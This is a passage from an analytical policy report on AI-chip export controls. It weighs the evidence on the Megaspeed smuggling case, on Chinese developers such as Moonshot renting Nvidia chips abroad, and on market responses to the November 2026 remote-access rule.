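The best-documented unresolved case is that of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It involves both a rental business that was probably legal and alleged smuggling, which press accounts often conflate.

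Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. By November 2025, Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more. It installed servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald notes that such rental was generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

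Investigators have been examining whether Megaspeed met that condition. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as security. New York Times reporters who visited the Singapore office found two employees and learned that most of the directors were based in China. Aaron Bartnick, a former Biden administration official, told the newspaper that the company raised "many red flags".

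In November 2026, the US government gave its account of the Megaspeed investigation in the US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026). The two departments said they rarely comment on open investigations but wanted to correct inaccurate information. According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents inspected the company with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

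吳's *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (2026) compares the press and official accounts of the Commerce inquiry. Several news organisations reported that it stalled after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted investigators in August 2025. According to the official account, the case passed to the Justice Department in the normal way after the inspection. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that Commerce did pause its inquiry, at the Justice Department's request. The press and official accounts could both be partly true, since one department can pause its inquiry while another continues.

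The smuggling allegation depends largely on a stock count. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips. Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one". Nvidia hasn't said how many it found in the extra warehouses. About 50,000 chips were missing from one count, which is weaker evidence of smuggling than finding them in China would be.

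Grunewald cites a larger claim from The Information, a technology news site. Two unnamed people who know Alice Huang told the site that she had helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, which brought about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is unclear how much these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's purchases. Singapore's police investigated Huang over suspected false declarations about server purchases but found insufficient evidence that she had committed offences. They warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role, and the government barred her from returning. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, and Malaysia is examining whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported AI hardware.

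"Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority", a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Court records document some of this trade. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips that were exported or nearly exported illegally.

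The same day, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules, and officials will refuse applications by default. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the stated ground, a "significant risk" that the firms are or will become involved in diversion, but the rule does not state that diversion took place. As of 24 November, Bot Mutiny had found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed.

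Some critics doubted that the listing would work. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that the listing lacked a footnote that usually extends such bans to foreign-made goods. BIS replied that its existing rules for advanced chips already cover those goods.

Megaspeed denies smuggling and says its business is lawful. The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the company has hired a US law firm to conduct a census of its chips. If published with serial numbers and locations, the census could settle the question of the 50,000 chips, but it would not establish who controlled Megaspeed. Another of the listed firms, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba says that Apex never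 diverted restricted chips and that it will use all legal means to protect its reputation.

### Records from the buyers' side

Selling restricted Nvidia chips is legal inside China, so buyers there have less reason than exporters to hide their transactions, and some have left public records. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reports that universities on the US blacklist obtained Nvidia hardware.

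Procurement records name an end user, which most smuggling cases don't. But they show only what a university wanted (in a tender) or what a supplier promised (in a contract award), and don't prove delivery. A blacklisted university may also need a licence for a chip that other Chinese buyers can import freely, so its purchase could break US rules without adding anything useful to frontier training.

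Plans to install chips are even weaker evidence of smuggling, because they show only that firms expected to find a supply. Quartz reported in 2025 that Chinese firms intended to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres.

According to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald describes, Moonshot AI, a leading developer that makes the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The filings say the servers belong to a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. In *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China*, Haslam (2026) reports on racks in a Chinese data centre with links to a $14 million loan and to Alice Huang.

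Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips in the models. This is evidence of which chip a developer used, but it doesn't show whether the chip was smuggled into China or rented in Malaysia.

### How each kind of record misleads

Prosecutions cover only the smuggling that investigators detect, and BIS has had few people to detect it. Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. The bureau spent about $55 million on enforcement in 2024, less than the estimated profits from three reported smuggling cases. Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly restrict its investigations inside China. Cases therefore tend to involve people or companies within reach of US or Singaporean police. Charges also become public long after the suspicious shipments,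 so smuggling may have been common even in a year with few prosecutions.

The Entity List is also biased towards what is politically convenient. Before Megaspeed, the Commerce Department had added no one since October 2025. The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the administration held back more than 100 firms that officials had flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. A company's absence from the list is thus poor evidence that it has done nothing wrong. The wave of action in November 2026 likewise reflects the scandal at Nvidia more than any sudden rise in smuggling.

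Companies' denials are some evidence, but the companies have a lot at stake. In 2025 Nvidia told the Financial Times that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". According to PC Gamer, the newspaper found no sign that Nvidia knew of the sales or took part in them. When other reports described sham data centres that smugglers had set up for inspectors and then dismantled, Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had seen nothing to substantiate them. Exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, so they have little reason to look hard for diversion.

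Estimates of chip smuggling can be too high or too low. Dealers exaggerate their stock, several may advertise the same chips, and a server may be counted twice if it appears in both an indictment and a reporter's account of the Chinese market. But a developer that arranges its own smuggling doesn't need to advertise, so estimates based on advertisements would miss it. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that evasion is probably more common than people suspect, because smugglers combine several methods.

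Together, the records support a total in the hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, though support for any single figure is much weaker. For the total to be below 100,000, most of the Super Micro allegations would have to be wrong, and the dealers' accounts and the trade data would have to be misleading too. For it to be above a million, investigators would have to have missed most of the trade, which is possible.

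### Chips in unknown hands

No cloud provider can monitor the users of smuggled chips or cut off their access, and a rule requiring providers to report large training runs would not cover runs on those chips. Smuggling probably reduces outside governments' visibility more per chip than any other way around the controls.

The Chinese government may know much more about smuggled chips than the US government. GamersNexus reporters met buyers, middlemen and repair shops in China and found people trading the chips as ordinary goods. The Chinese government could presumably trace many of the larger clusters if it wanted to. How much oversight is lost therefore depends partly on what China requires of its own developers.

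The size of the smuggling trade limits how much it can reduce the share of the world's AI compute under strong oversight. If every smuggled chip would otherwise have gone to a place with strong oversight, smuggling would have lowered that share by about 3 percentage points at the end of 2025 on Epoch's central estimate, and by about 7 points at the top of its range. The share of frontier training under strong oversight could change by more or less than this.

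Risk depends more on how the chips are distributed than on how many there are. One vendor described typical orders of 200 or 300 chips, far too few to train a leading model. The Super Micro case involves about 80,000 chips sent through a single intermediary, enough for a serious frontier project if they all reached one buyer. Epoch's central estimate is close to what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025, but nobody outside China knows whether those chips are in a few large clusters or thousands of small ones.

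Grunewald and Fist propose that chip designers add software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China. Regular checks would replace much of the guesswork about detection rates. They would also show which exporters had lost track of their chips, but not what anyone trains on them.

The November 2026 rule on data centres could increase or reduce smuggling. Chinese developers who lose rented capacity abroad have more reason to buy smuggled chips, which would move their work from known sites to unknown ones. But the rule also requires licences for most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, the countries through which most of the large alleged diversions ran.

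## Reports of Chinese developers renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, it was usually legal for Chinese developers to rent abroad the same Nvidia chips that smugglers were bringing into China. The public evidence of these rentals comes mostly from press reports based on unnamed sources, along with one White House accusation and a few commercial documents. It leaves little doubt that leading Chinese companies used restricted chips in other countries, but it gives much less information about which models they trained there.

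### Why renting was usually legal

In a typical rental, a company without a Chinese parent bought servers and installed them in a country such as Malaysia, where it needed no US licence before November 2026. A Chinese customer sent its training data to the site, ran its programs on the chips and copied the finished weights home. BIS counted the delivery of the servers as an export, but not the sale of time on them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that the agency similarly let foreigners use software on an American server as long as they couldn't download it or receive its code.

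The main exception concerned ownership. A Chinese company could rent a server in Kuala Lumpur, but a supplier needed a licence to sell it the same server there. The law firm Greenberg Traurig dates this requirement to November 2023, when the headquarters test took effect. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in guidance that the requirement still applied despite its decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Framework. Some companies had apparently hoped it did not, because US officials were examining whether firms had used a loophole to ship chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad.

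The Chinese business magazine Caijing described three further exceptions in an article that 华尔街见闻 republished in August 2026. A company on the Entity List or the US Treasury's sanctions list could face penalties for renting controlled chips without permission. So could a customer that hid its real owner behind a shell company or gave the cloud provider false documents. The article also described moving the chips themselves to China as smuggling.

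A blacklisting did not necessarily cover a company's subsidiaries. BIS extended the Entity List to majority-owned affiliates on 29 September 2025, but suspended the change until 9 November 2026 after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. BIS had also warned in May 2025 that suppliers might need a licence if they knew that a Chinese customer would use the chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

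Licences to sell chips could include conditions. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began considering licences for sales to China and required applicants to list any remote users located or headquartered in China or several other countries. Most of the Southeast Asian data centres that served Chinese customers had no such licence, so this requirement did not apply to them.

Whether past rentals were legal is still open to argument. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. Operators that believed their 2025 rentals were lawful may therefore disagree with BIS.

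### Moonshot and the Thai chips

The case that drew the most attention concerns Moonshot AI, a Beijing company. On 17 July 2026 it released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters (weights). According to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), K3 scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest American models.

Five days after the release, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with banned Nvidia GB300 chips and "has accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House*). The GB300 is one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

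The law treats acquiring servers differently from accessing them. If Moonshot bought GB300 servers, the sale needed a licence wherever the servers were located. If it rented time on a Thai company's servers, this was probably lawful unless one of the exceptions applied. Kratsios described both as breaches but did not name the Thai company or say how many chips were involved.

He also said only that Moonshot "likely" used the chips for training, and he referred to its models in general when he mentioned Thailand. Later accounts are more definite. Caijing's article reports him as saying, without the "likely", that Moonshot trained its models on a GB300 cluster in Thailand, and the headline *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) links the chips directly to K3. Thailand is a plausible location for at least part of K3's training, but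 nobody has publicly established where it took place.

The accusation is hard to assess. As a White House science adviser, Kratsios may have seen intelligence that he cannot publish. But according to Stanciuc's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the post was not coordinated with the Commerce Department, which enforces the export rules. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which means training K3 on Fable's answers. Chow (2026) notes in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs were used to train K3, and that researchers disagreed about whether the release dates left enough time for distillation.

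Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). This denial doesn't address the chips. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had answered a request for comment as of the day after the post.

A few days later, BIS's enforcement arm began reviewing how Chinese companies reached Nvidia chips overseas. According to Stanciuc, the office was compiling one list of countries whose black markets sent chips to China and another of countries where Chinese companies used chips remotely. The second list was unusual for an enforcement office because remote use was legal at the time. The review is good evidence that officials thought such rentals were common enough to list by country, though it doesn't confirm the claim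 about Moonshot.

Other reports make it more believable that Moonshot was looking for chips in several countries. In late July, The Information reported that the company wanted more Blackwells for its next model, Kimi K4, which would be significantly larger than K3 (Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*). Moonshot also had a $150 million deal to use Blackwells in Indonesia but dropped it after the November rule, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

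### ByteDance, Alibaba and an earlier Indonesian case

Reports about China's largest technology companies describe bigger operations but give less detail about the work. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, generally leased from non-Chinese owners. Its sources, unnamed people with knowledge of the arrangements, said training abroad had grown steadily since April 2025, when the US restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China.

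Alibaba's clearest link to particular hardware is through Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that rented it Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia. Accounts of that relationship contain more detail about who owned and financed the chips than about which models Alibaba ran on them.

ByteDance's best-documented plan involves Malaysia. In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the company was working with a Southeast Asian firm, Aolani Cloud, to use about 500 Blackwell systems there, containing some 36,000 B200 chips. At a little over two H100s per chip, that is more than 72,000 H100-equivalents, or about an eighth of what the Nusajaya campus in Johor holds. ByteDance reportedly wanted the chips both for research outside China and to meet demand from customers abroad, so they should not all be counted as training capacity. Some may also have been for recommending videos, which BIS later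 exempted from its data-centre rule.

An earlier, smaller case in Indonesia is easier to follow because the press named each company involved. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought 32 server racks containing about 2,300 Blackwell chips for around $100 million and installed them in Jakarta. The customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that wanted to train models for finance and health research. The arrangement appears to have been legal as long as Indosat owned the chips and INF Tech had no military purpose.

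The same newspaper had reported in June 2025 that four engineers from an unnamed Chinese company flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, each with 15 hard drives of 80 terabytes in their luggage. Sending all 4.8 petabytes over the internet would have taken a long time and might have attracted attention. The company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre and used them to train a model. The story describes the whole process, but readers can't check it against the company's records or connect it to a known model.

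### Moonshot's approaches to European providers

By the autumn of 2026, Moonshot was looking beyond Southeast Asia for chips to rent. CNBC reported that it was in talks with at least one European data centre to lease clusters of 8,000 or more Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. The company mainly wanted them for inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests) but also asked about capacity for training.

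*Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) describes the possible suppliers as "neoclouds", younger cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. US law still allowed these companies to sell computing time to Chinese customers when the reports appeared in early November, but the new rule took effect two weeks later. A cluster of 8,000 Blackwells is more than 20 times the rule's threshold, so a supplier that accepted Moonshot as a customer would now need a licence for the chips.

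These were talks, and there is no report that Moonshot used a European cluster, but they show that a Chinese developer might rent chips abroad to serve its users as well as to train models. K3 is so large that most companies would struggle to run it on their own machines, and Moonshot needs many chips to offer it as a service. According to China Money Network, Reuters reported in August that Moonshot was also in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting K3 on their clouds in return for up to 30 percent of the related revenue. Because K3's weights are public, American companies can run it on their own chips without exporting any.

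The table sets out the main cases.

| Developer and place | Chips | Work | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, Thailand | GB300s, number unknown | "Likely" training | Public accusation by a White House official |
| Alibaba and ByteDance, Southeast Asia | Not stated | Training | Unnamed sources |
| ByteDance, Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s, planned | Research and serving customers | Press report of a plan |
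| INF Tech, Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | Training | Press report naming the companies |
| Unnamed developer, Malaysia | About 300 servers | Training | Press report |
| Moonshot, Europe | Clusters of 8,000 or more, sought | Mainly running models | Press report of talks |

### Training abroad, running models at home

A common compromise among Chinese developers is to train models abroad and run them at home, which the Chinese business press calls 外训内推, or "train outside, infer inside". One person in the industry told Caijing that they had spent the past year or two helping Chinese companies inspect data centres in Southeast Asia.

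Running models in China is faster for Chinese users and avoids sending their personal data abroad, which Chinese law makes difficult. But the European talks and ByteDance's Malaysian plan don't fully fit the pattern. Companies with foreign customers also have reason to run models outside China.

Neither Caijing nor the US government gives an estimate of how much training takes place abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the November rule without saying how much computing power companies had obtained through third countries, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) points out.

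The best available estimate, from the Institute for Progress, is that rented capacity abroad makes up 23 percent of China's computing power in 2026. This is roughly consistent with Erich Grunewald's estimate that smuggled and remotely used chips together supply almost half of China's AI compute. If rentals provide 23 percent and, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, a third of the remaining 77 percent is smuggled, the two add up to about 49 percent. This shows only that the estimates are compatible, because they cover different dates and may rely on some of the same data.

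If companies mostly train abroad and run models at home, the foreign share of training must be higher than the foreign share of all compute. Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese companies use 40 percent of their total compute for training, and 80 percent of the compute they rent abroad. Training abroad would then take up about 18 percent of their total compute (80 percent of the 23 percent rented abroad), which is 46 percent of all their training. The true share could be well above or below this, since neither assumed figure is public. The calculation also covers training of every size, from small experiments to frontier models.

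### How strong the evidence is

Some of the reports share a source, so there is far less evidence about Moonshot than the number of headlines suggests. Bloomberg, the South China Morning Post, The Next Web and Caijing all covered the same accusation from Kratsios's post. The articles about Europe go back to CNBC, and the one about Kimi K4 goes back to The Information.

Unnamed sources can be useful evidence, particularly when they give details that a company could easily disprove, such as the number of racks in Jakarta. But cloud companies may exaggerate demand to attract investors, rivals may want a competitor investigated, and officials may want support for a new rule. Chinese developers have a reason to understate their use of restricted chips, since admitting it risks sanctions. In July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened Moonshot with sanctions and a place on the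 Entity List, though over distillation rather than chips.

Selective reporting is a bigger problem for anyone trying to estimate a total. Reporters look for developers who get round the controls, and a company that trains on permitted chips in China rarely makes the news. DeepSeek is a partial exception. The Financial Times described it as still training inside China, with Nvidia chips it had collected before the export bans. Many less famous developers could be doing the same without being reported on. A list of known rentals therefore can't show what proportion of Chinese developers rent abroad, even if every entry is correct.

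Press reports can also understate how much renting takes place. A lawful rental leads to no seizure or criminal charge, and both sides usually want the contract kept private. Before August 2026 the US government had little reason to collect records of an activity it did not prohibit. Reporters may therefore have missed large, legal leases while giving a great deal of attention to small ones with a colourful detail.

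The claim that Chinese developers rent many chips abroad is well supported, because press reports match the Chinese industry's own description of its practice and the growth of Chinese-linked data centres in Southeast Asia. The evidence for claims about individual models is much weaker. The public evidence linking Kimi K3 to Thailand is one sentence from an official who did not claim to be certain.

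### What the developers would have done otherwise

Without US chip controls, Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance would probably have done much of their training in China's half-empty data centres. The reported rise in training abroad after the H20 restrictions supports this.

Chinese policy was probably an obstacle too. According to Ferreira's headline, Moonshot circumvented Chinese import controls as well as American export controls. A company that Beijing prevents from importing Nvidia chips has a reason to rent them abroad even when Washington would grant a licence. Some of the work in Malaysia and Thailand might therefore have stayed there even if the US had relaxed its rules.

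Another comparison is with a case where the chip controls remain but developers cannot rent abroad. They would have had to use domestic chips, older stocks or smuggled Nvidia chips, or train smaller models. Financing documents about Moonshot's alleged rental of Nvidia servers inside China give an idea of what this would cost. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of an August 2026 deal for 32 B300 servers in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China, priced at 432 million yuan ($64.8 million).

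That is about $2 million per server. Bloomberg put this at roughly 350 percent above the going rate in the United States, which implies a US rate of about $450,000. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal covers only 256 chips, far too few to train a leading model, and Moonshot signed it after K3 came out. If the company had to pay a similar premium for thousands of chips, it might well train less.

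Moonshot disputes the documents, which no longer mentioned it after Bloomberg asked for comment. Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained a US export licence. If the documents are accurate, Moonshot was seeking Blackwell chips inside China as well as abroad, so training there is a realistic alternative for at least part of its work.

In both comparisons, the most likely alternative to a cluster in Thailand is a cluster in China, or no training run. Renting in Thailand therefore moved the work out of a well-monitored place only if China counts as one. It may have made the work easier for outsiders to see. The operator of a foreign data centre knows it has a Chinese customer and can cut that customer off, and BIS can question the operator. By contrast, the Qingyang servers became publicly known only because their owner used them and the Moonshot contract as security for a 200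 million yuan bank loan.

If the 23 percent estimate is right, the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad is about 3 percent of the world's total. Even if all of it would otherwise have been under strong oversight, its location abroad would have lowered the well-monitored share of the world's compute by at most 3 percentage points. The effect on frontier training could be larger, because Chinese companies seem to reserve foreign chips for their most demanding work.

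The European talks are the case most likely to reverse the usual argument. If Moonshot had leased a cluster in the European Union, some of its work would have moved from China to a place with its own AI regulator. A US rule that prevents such a lease could keep that work in China, where American and European officials are much less likely to find out about it. How much oversight would be lost depends on whether European law applies to a foreign developer that only rents machines there, and on what China already requires of Moonshot.

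## What happened before and after the rules changed

Counting the chips in Malaysia does not explain why they are there. Comparing the periods before and after a rule change gives better evidence of cause, because the law can change within a month while land prices, power supplies and developers' ambitions stay much the same. Researchers need a clear date when the rule began to affect decisions, enough time afterwards for companies to respond, and a comparison group of buyers or countries that the change did not affect.

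The two most recent changes that reached well beyond China are the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 and the remote-access rule of November 2026. The Framework never took effect. The remote-access rule took effect, but the evidence on it covers less than three weeks, ending on 6 December 2026.

### Four months of the Diffusion Framework

Exporters did not have to comply with most of the Framework until 15 May 2025, or with the rest until January 2026, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. The Trump administration dropped it before the caps had blocked any orders.

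Any effect had to come through companies' expectations, and it could have gone in either direction. A Malaysian data-centre company might have hurried to import chips before the caps began, or shelved a project that the caps would have left half empty. These responses would partly cancel out in national totals. Many companies must also have doubted that the new administration would keep its predecessor's rule, so even a clear lack of response would be weak evidence of how companies would react to caps they expected to last.

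Companies went on announcing large projects in those months. On 21 January 2025 OpenAI and its partners presented Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres in the United States. Construction of the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had begun in 2024, before the Framework was published, so the Framework may not explain the project, even though it was meant to encourage such concentration. G42 announced its 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi in May, the month the caps were withdrawn. The caps may have held the project back, or G42 and its American partners may have been waiting for President Trump's tour of the Gulf that month.

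Hardware figures don't help either. A large site takes about two years to go from approval to running chips, so the sites that opened in early 2025 reflect earlier decisions. The Nusajaya campus in Johor grew very fast between the end of 2024 and January 2026, but growth over thirteen months doesn't show whether orders sped up or stalled during four of those months.

The eighteen allies exempt from the caps would be a natural comparison group for the middle tier. But the comparison would require monthly order data broken down by the chips' actual destination, and Nvidia reports sales by billing address.

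### The weeks before the November rule

BIS gave little formal warning of the remote-access rule. It filed the text on 16 November and put it into force three days later. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that the "interim final" form let the Commerce Department skip the usual notice and comment. A surprise rule makes a cleaner test because companies can't adjust in advance, but this one was only partly a surprise.

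In early October, Chinese companies were still signing large leases abroad. ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Secures $7 Billion Oracle Cloud Deal to Access AI Chips* (2026) describes Tencent's five-year lease of about 100,000 advanced chips in Southeast Asia from the American company Oracle, with an estimated 30 percent due upfront. Tencent, which makes the Hunyuan models, wanted the chips to train its next generation of models. Even if each chip were no faster than an H100, the lease would be more than 130 times the November threshold.

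Nvidia itself then began to restrict such rentals. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that by 7 November the company was telling cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the price of a server with B300s, among Nvidia's best Blackwell chips, had already reached $2.8 million on the Chinese grey market.

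The scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, formerly of Megaspeed, broke at about the same time. In a Reuters report from 12 November, carried by AsiaOne as *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), three unnamed people said that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed securing Nvidia capacity abroad, other companies had contacted data centres about reserving it, and smaller laboratories were considering the same. The companies feared that the scandal would help the Remote Access Security Act through the Senate. Traders inside China had started to stockpile restricted chips. Before BIS announced the rule, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that officials were completing it.

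The Reuters report describes enquiries and internal discussions, not signed contracts, so it doesn't show how much capacity Chinese companies secured before 19 November. It is still a reason not to use the weeks before that date as a baseline, because any reservations companies brought forward would make the later drop look larger than the rule's lasting effect. Nvidia's quota would make the drop look smaller if it ended some rentals before the rule could.

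### Orders, loans and prices after 19 November

The clearest response by a single company came from Moonshot, which The Information reported had dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre the week BIS announced the rule. The timing makes the rule a very likely cause, though the account relies on unnamed sources. The deal was small by the standards of frontier training. At the late-November rent of $7.19 an hour for a B300, $150 million would pay for about 2,400 chips for one year or 800 for three.

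The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but suppliers went further. Nvidia reportedly stopped server shipments to all four countries. Nanos and colleagues cite the Korean outlet Chosun Biz for this, and add that Dell and Super Micro have told customers there that they cannot ship servers already ordered. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) gives a similar account from an industry insider, who called the suspension temporary.

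Companies that sell Nvidia chips have also reportedly told neoclouds that they will supply nothing if any of the capacity goes to Chinese renters, according to two unnamed sources cited by CNBC (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). This is stricter than the BIS rule, which allows rentals to Chinese companies below a threshold, and Nvidia's earlier quota, which allowed them up to about half of a provider's business. Sellers have good reason to be strict, because a violation could bring prosecution or a hearing in Congress, and new B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, so a seller that refuses a risky customer can easily find another.

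This caution may spoil the comparison between Malaysian buyers with a US parent, whom the rule exempts, and everyone else. If Nvidia has halted shipments to exempt buyers as well, shipments to both groups will have fallen. It is unclear from the reports whether it has. Comparing Southeast Asia with Brazil is a partial substitute, because Brazil faces the same licence requirement but does not appear in the reports of the halt. A steeper fall in Southeast Asia would point to Nvidia's caution or the loss of Chinese tenants, not the licence requirement alone.

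Banks have reacted too. When a company with a Malaysian data centre and many Chinese clients recently tried to extend its loans, the lenders delayed, citing due diligence, according to Yicai Global. Garcia Herrero counts $48 billion in syndicated loans for Southeast Asian data centres since 2023, with the region's own banks as the largest known lenders. If those banks become nervous about the whole sector, the rule could slow even projects with no Chinese tenants.

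The largest figure for the rule's effect is the $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that the research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked as delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The amount of compute this represents depends heavily on the price. At the rate of Tencent's lease, which works out at $70,000 per chip over five years, it would cover about 180,000 chips. At the hourly rent for a B300, it would cover only about 40,000 chips for five years. The total also includes delayed contracts, which may still go ahead if BIS grants a licence.

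Rents have fallen, but they began to fall before the rule. Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for AI computing capacity, puts the rent for a B300 at $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 on 24 November. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Ronit Jain, told Bloomberg the price had already fallen during October. A year earlier the rent was $4.55. Two readings are too few to show whether the decline sped up after 19 November.

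Prices inside China moved in the opposite direction. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that a B300 server there cost up to $3.4 million in late November, five to six times the American price.

| Indicator | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for a B300, per hour | $7.72 (end of October) | $7.19 (24 November) |
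| B300 server on the Chinese grey market | $2.8 million (early November) | Up to $3.4 million (late November) |
| Chinese business that suppliers let neoclouds take | About half | None, according to some sellers |
| Wait for a new B300 order | Not reported | 26–40 weeks |

Prices rose in China while rents fell outside it, which is what one would expect if moving compute from one market to the other had become harder. A general fall in demand for AI chips would have lowered prices everywhere. Still, both trends started before 19 November, and the table compares asking prices from different reports. The Megaspeed investigation would also have frightened smugglers and their suppliers without any new rule. The price gap is therefore better evidence for the effect of the whole crackdown than for the effect of the remote-access rule alone.

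### What Chinese developers expect for their next models

The rule's stated aim was to make it harder for companies from China and other countries of concern to train advanced models. The developers' schedules therefore measure its effect more directly than rents do, although for now these schedules are expectations.

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that interval to stretch to twelve months or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to Reuters sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has not yet reached this worst case. If the interval depended only on compute, a doubling would imply that the company could still find about half of its present training capacity elsewhere, in domestic chips, smuggled chips or older stock. This is only a rough guide, because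 the interval also depends on research, data and model size.

The rule's effect is hard to separate from other causes of delay at Z.ai, another Beijing developer. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of the Reuters sources said the model was late partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation (training on their models' answers). OpenAI and Anthropic had been tightening those defences before BIS announced the rule. Z.ai still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the source thought the computing restrictions could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

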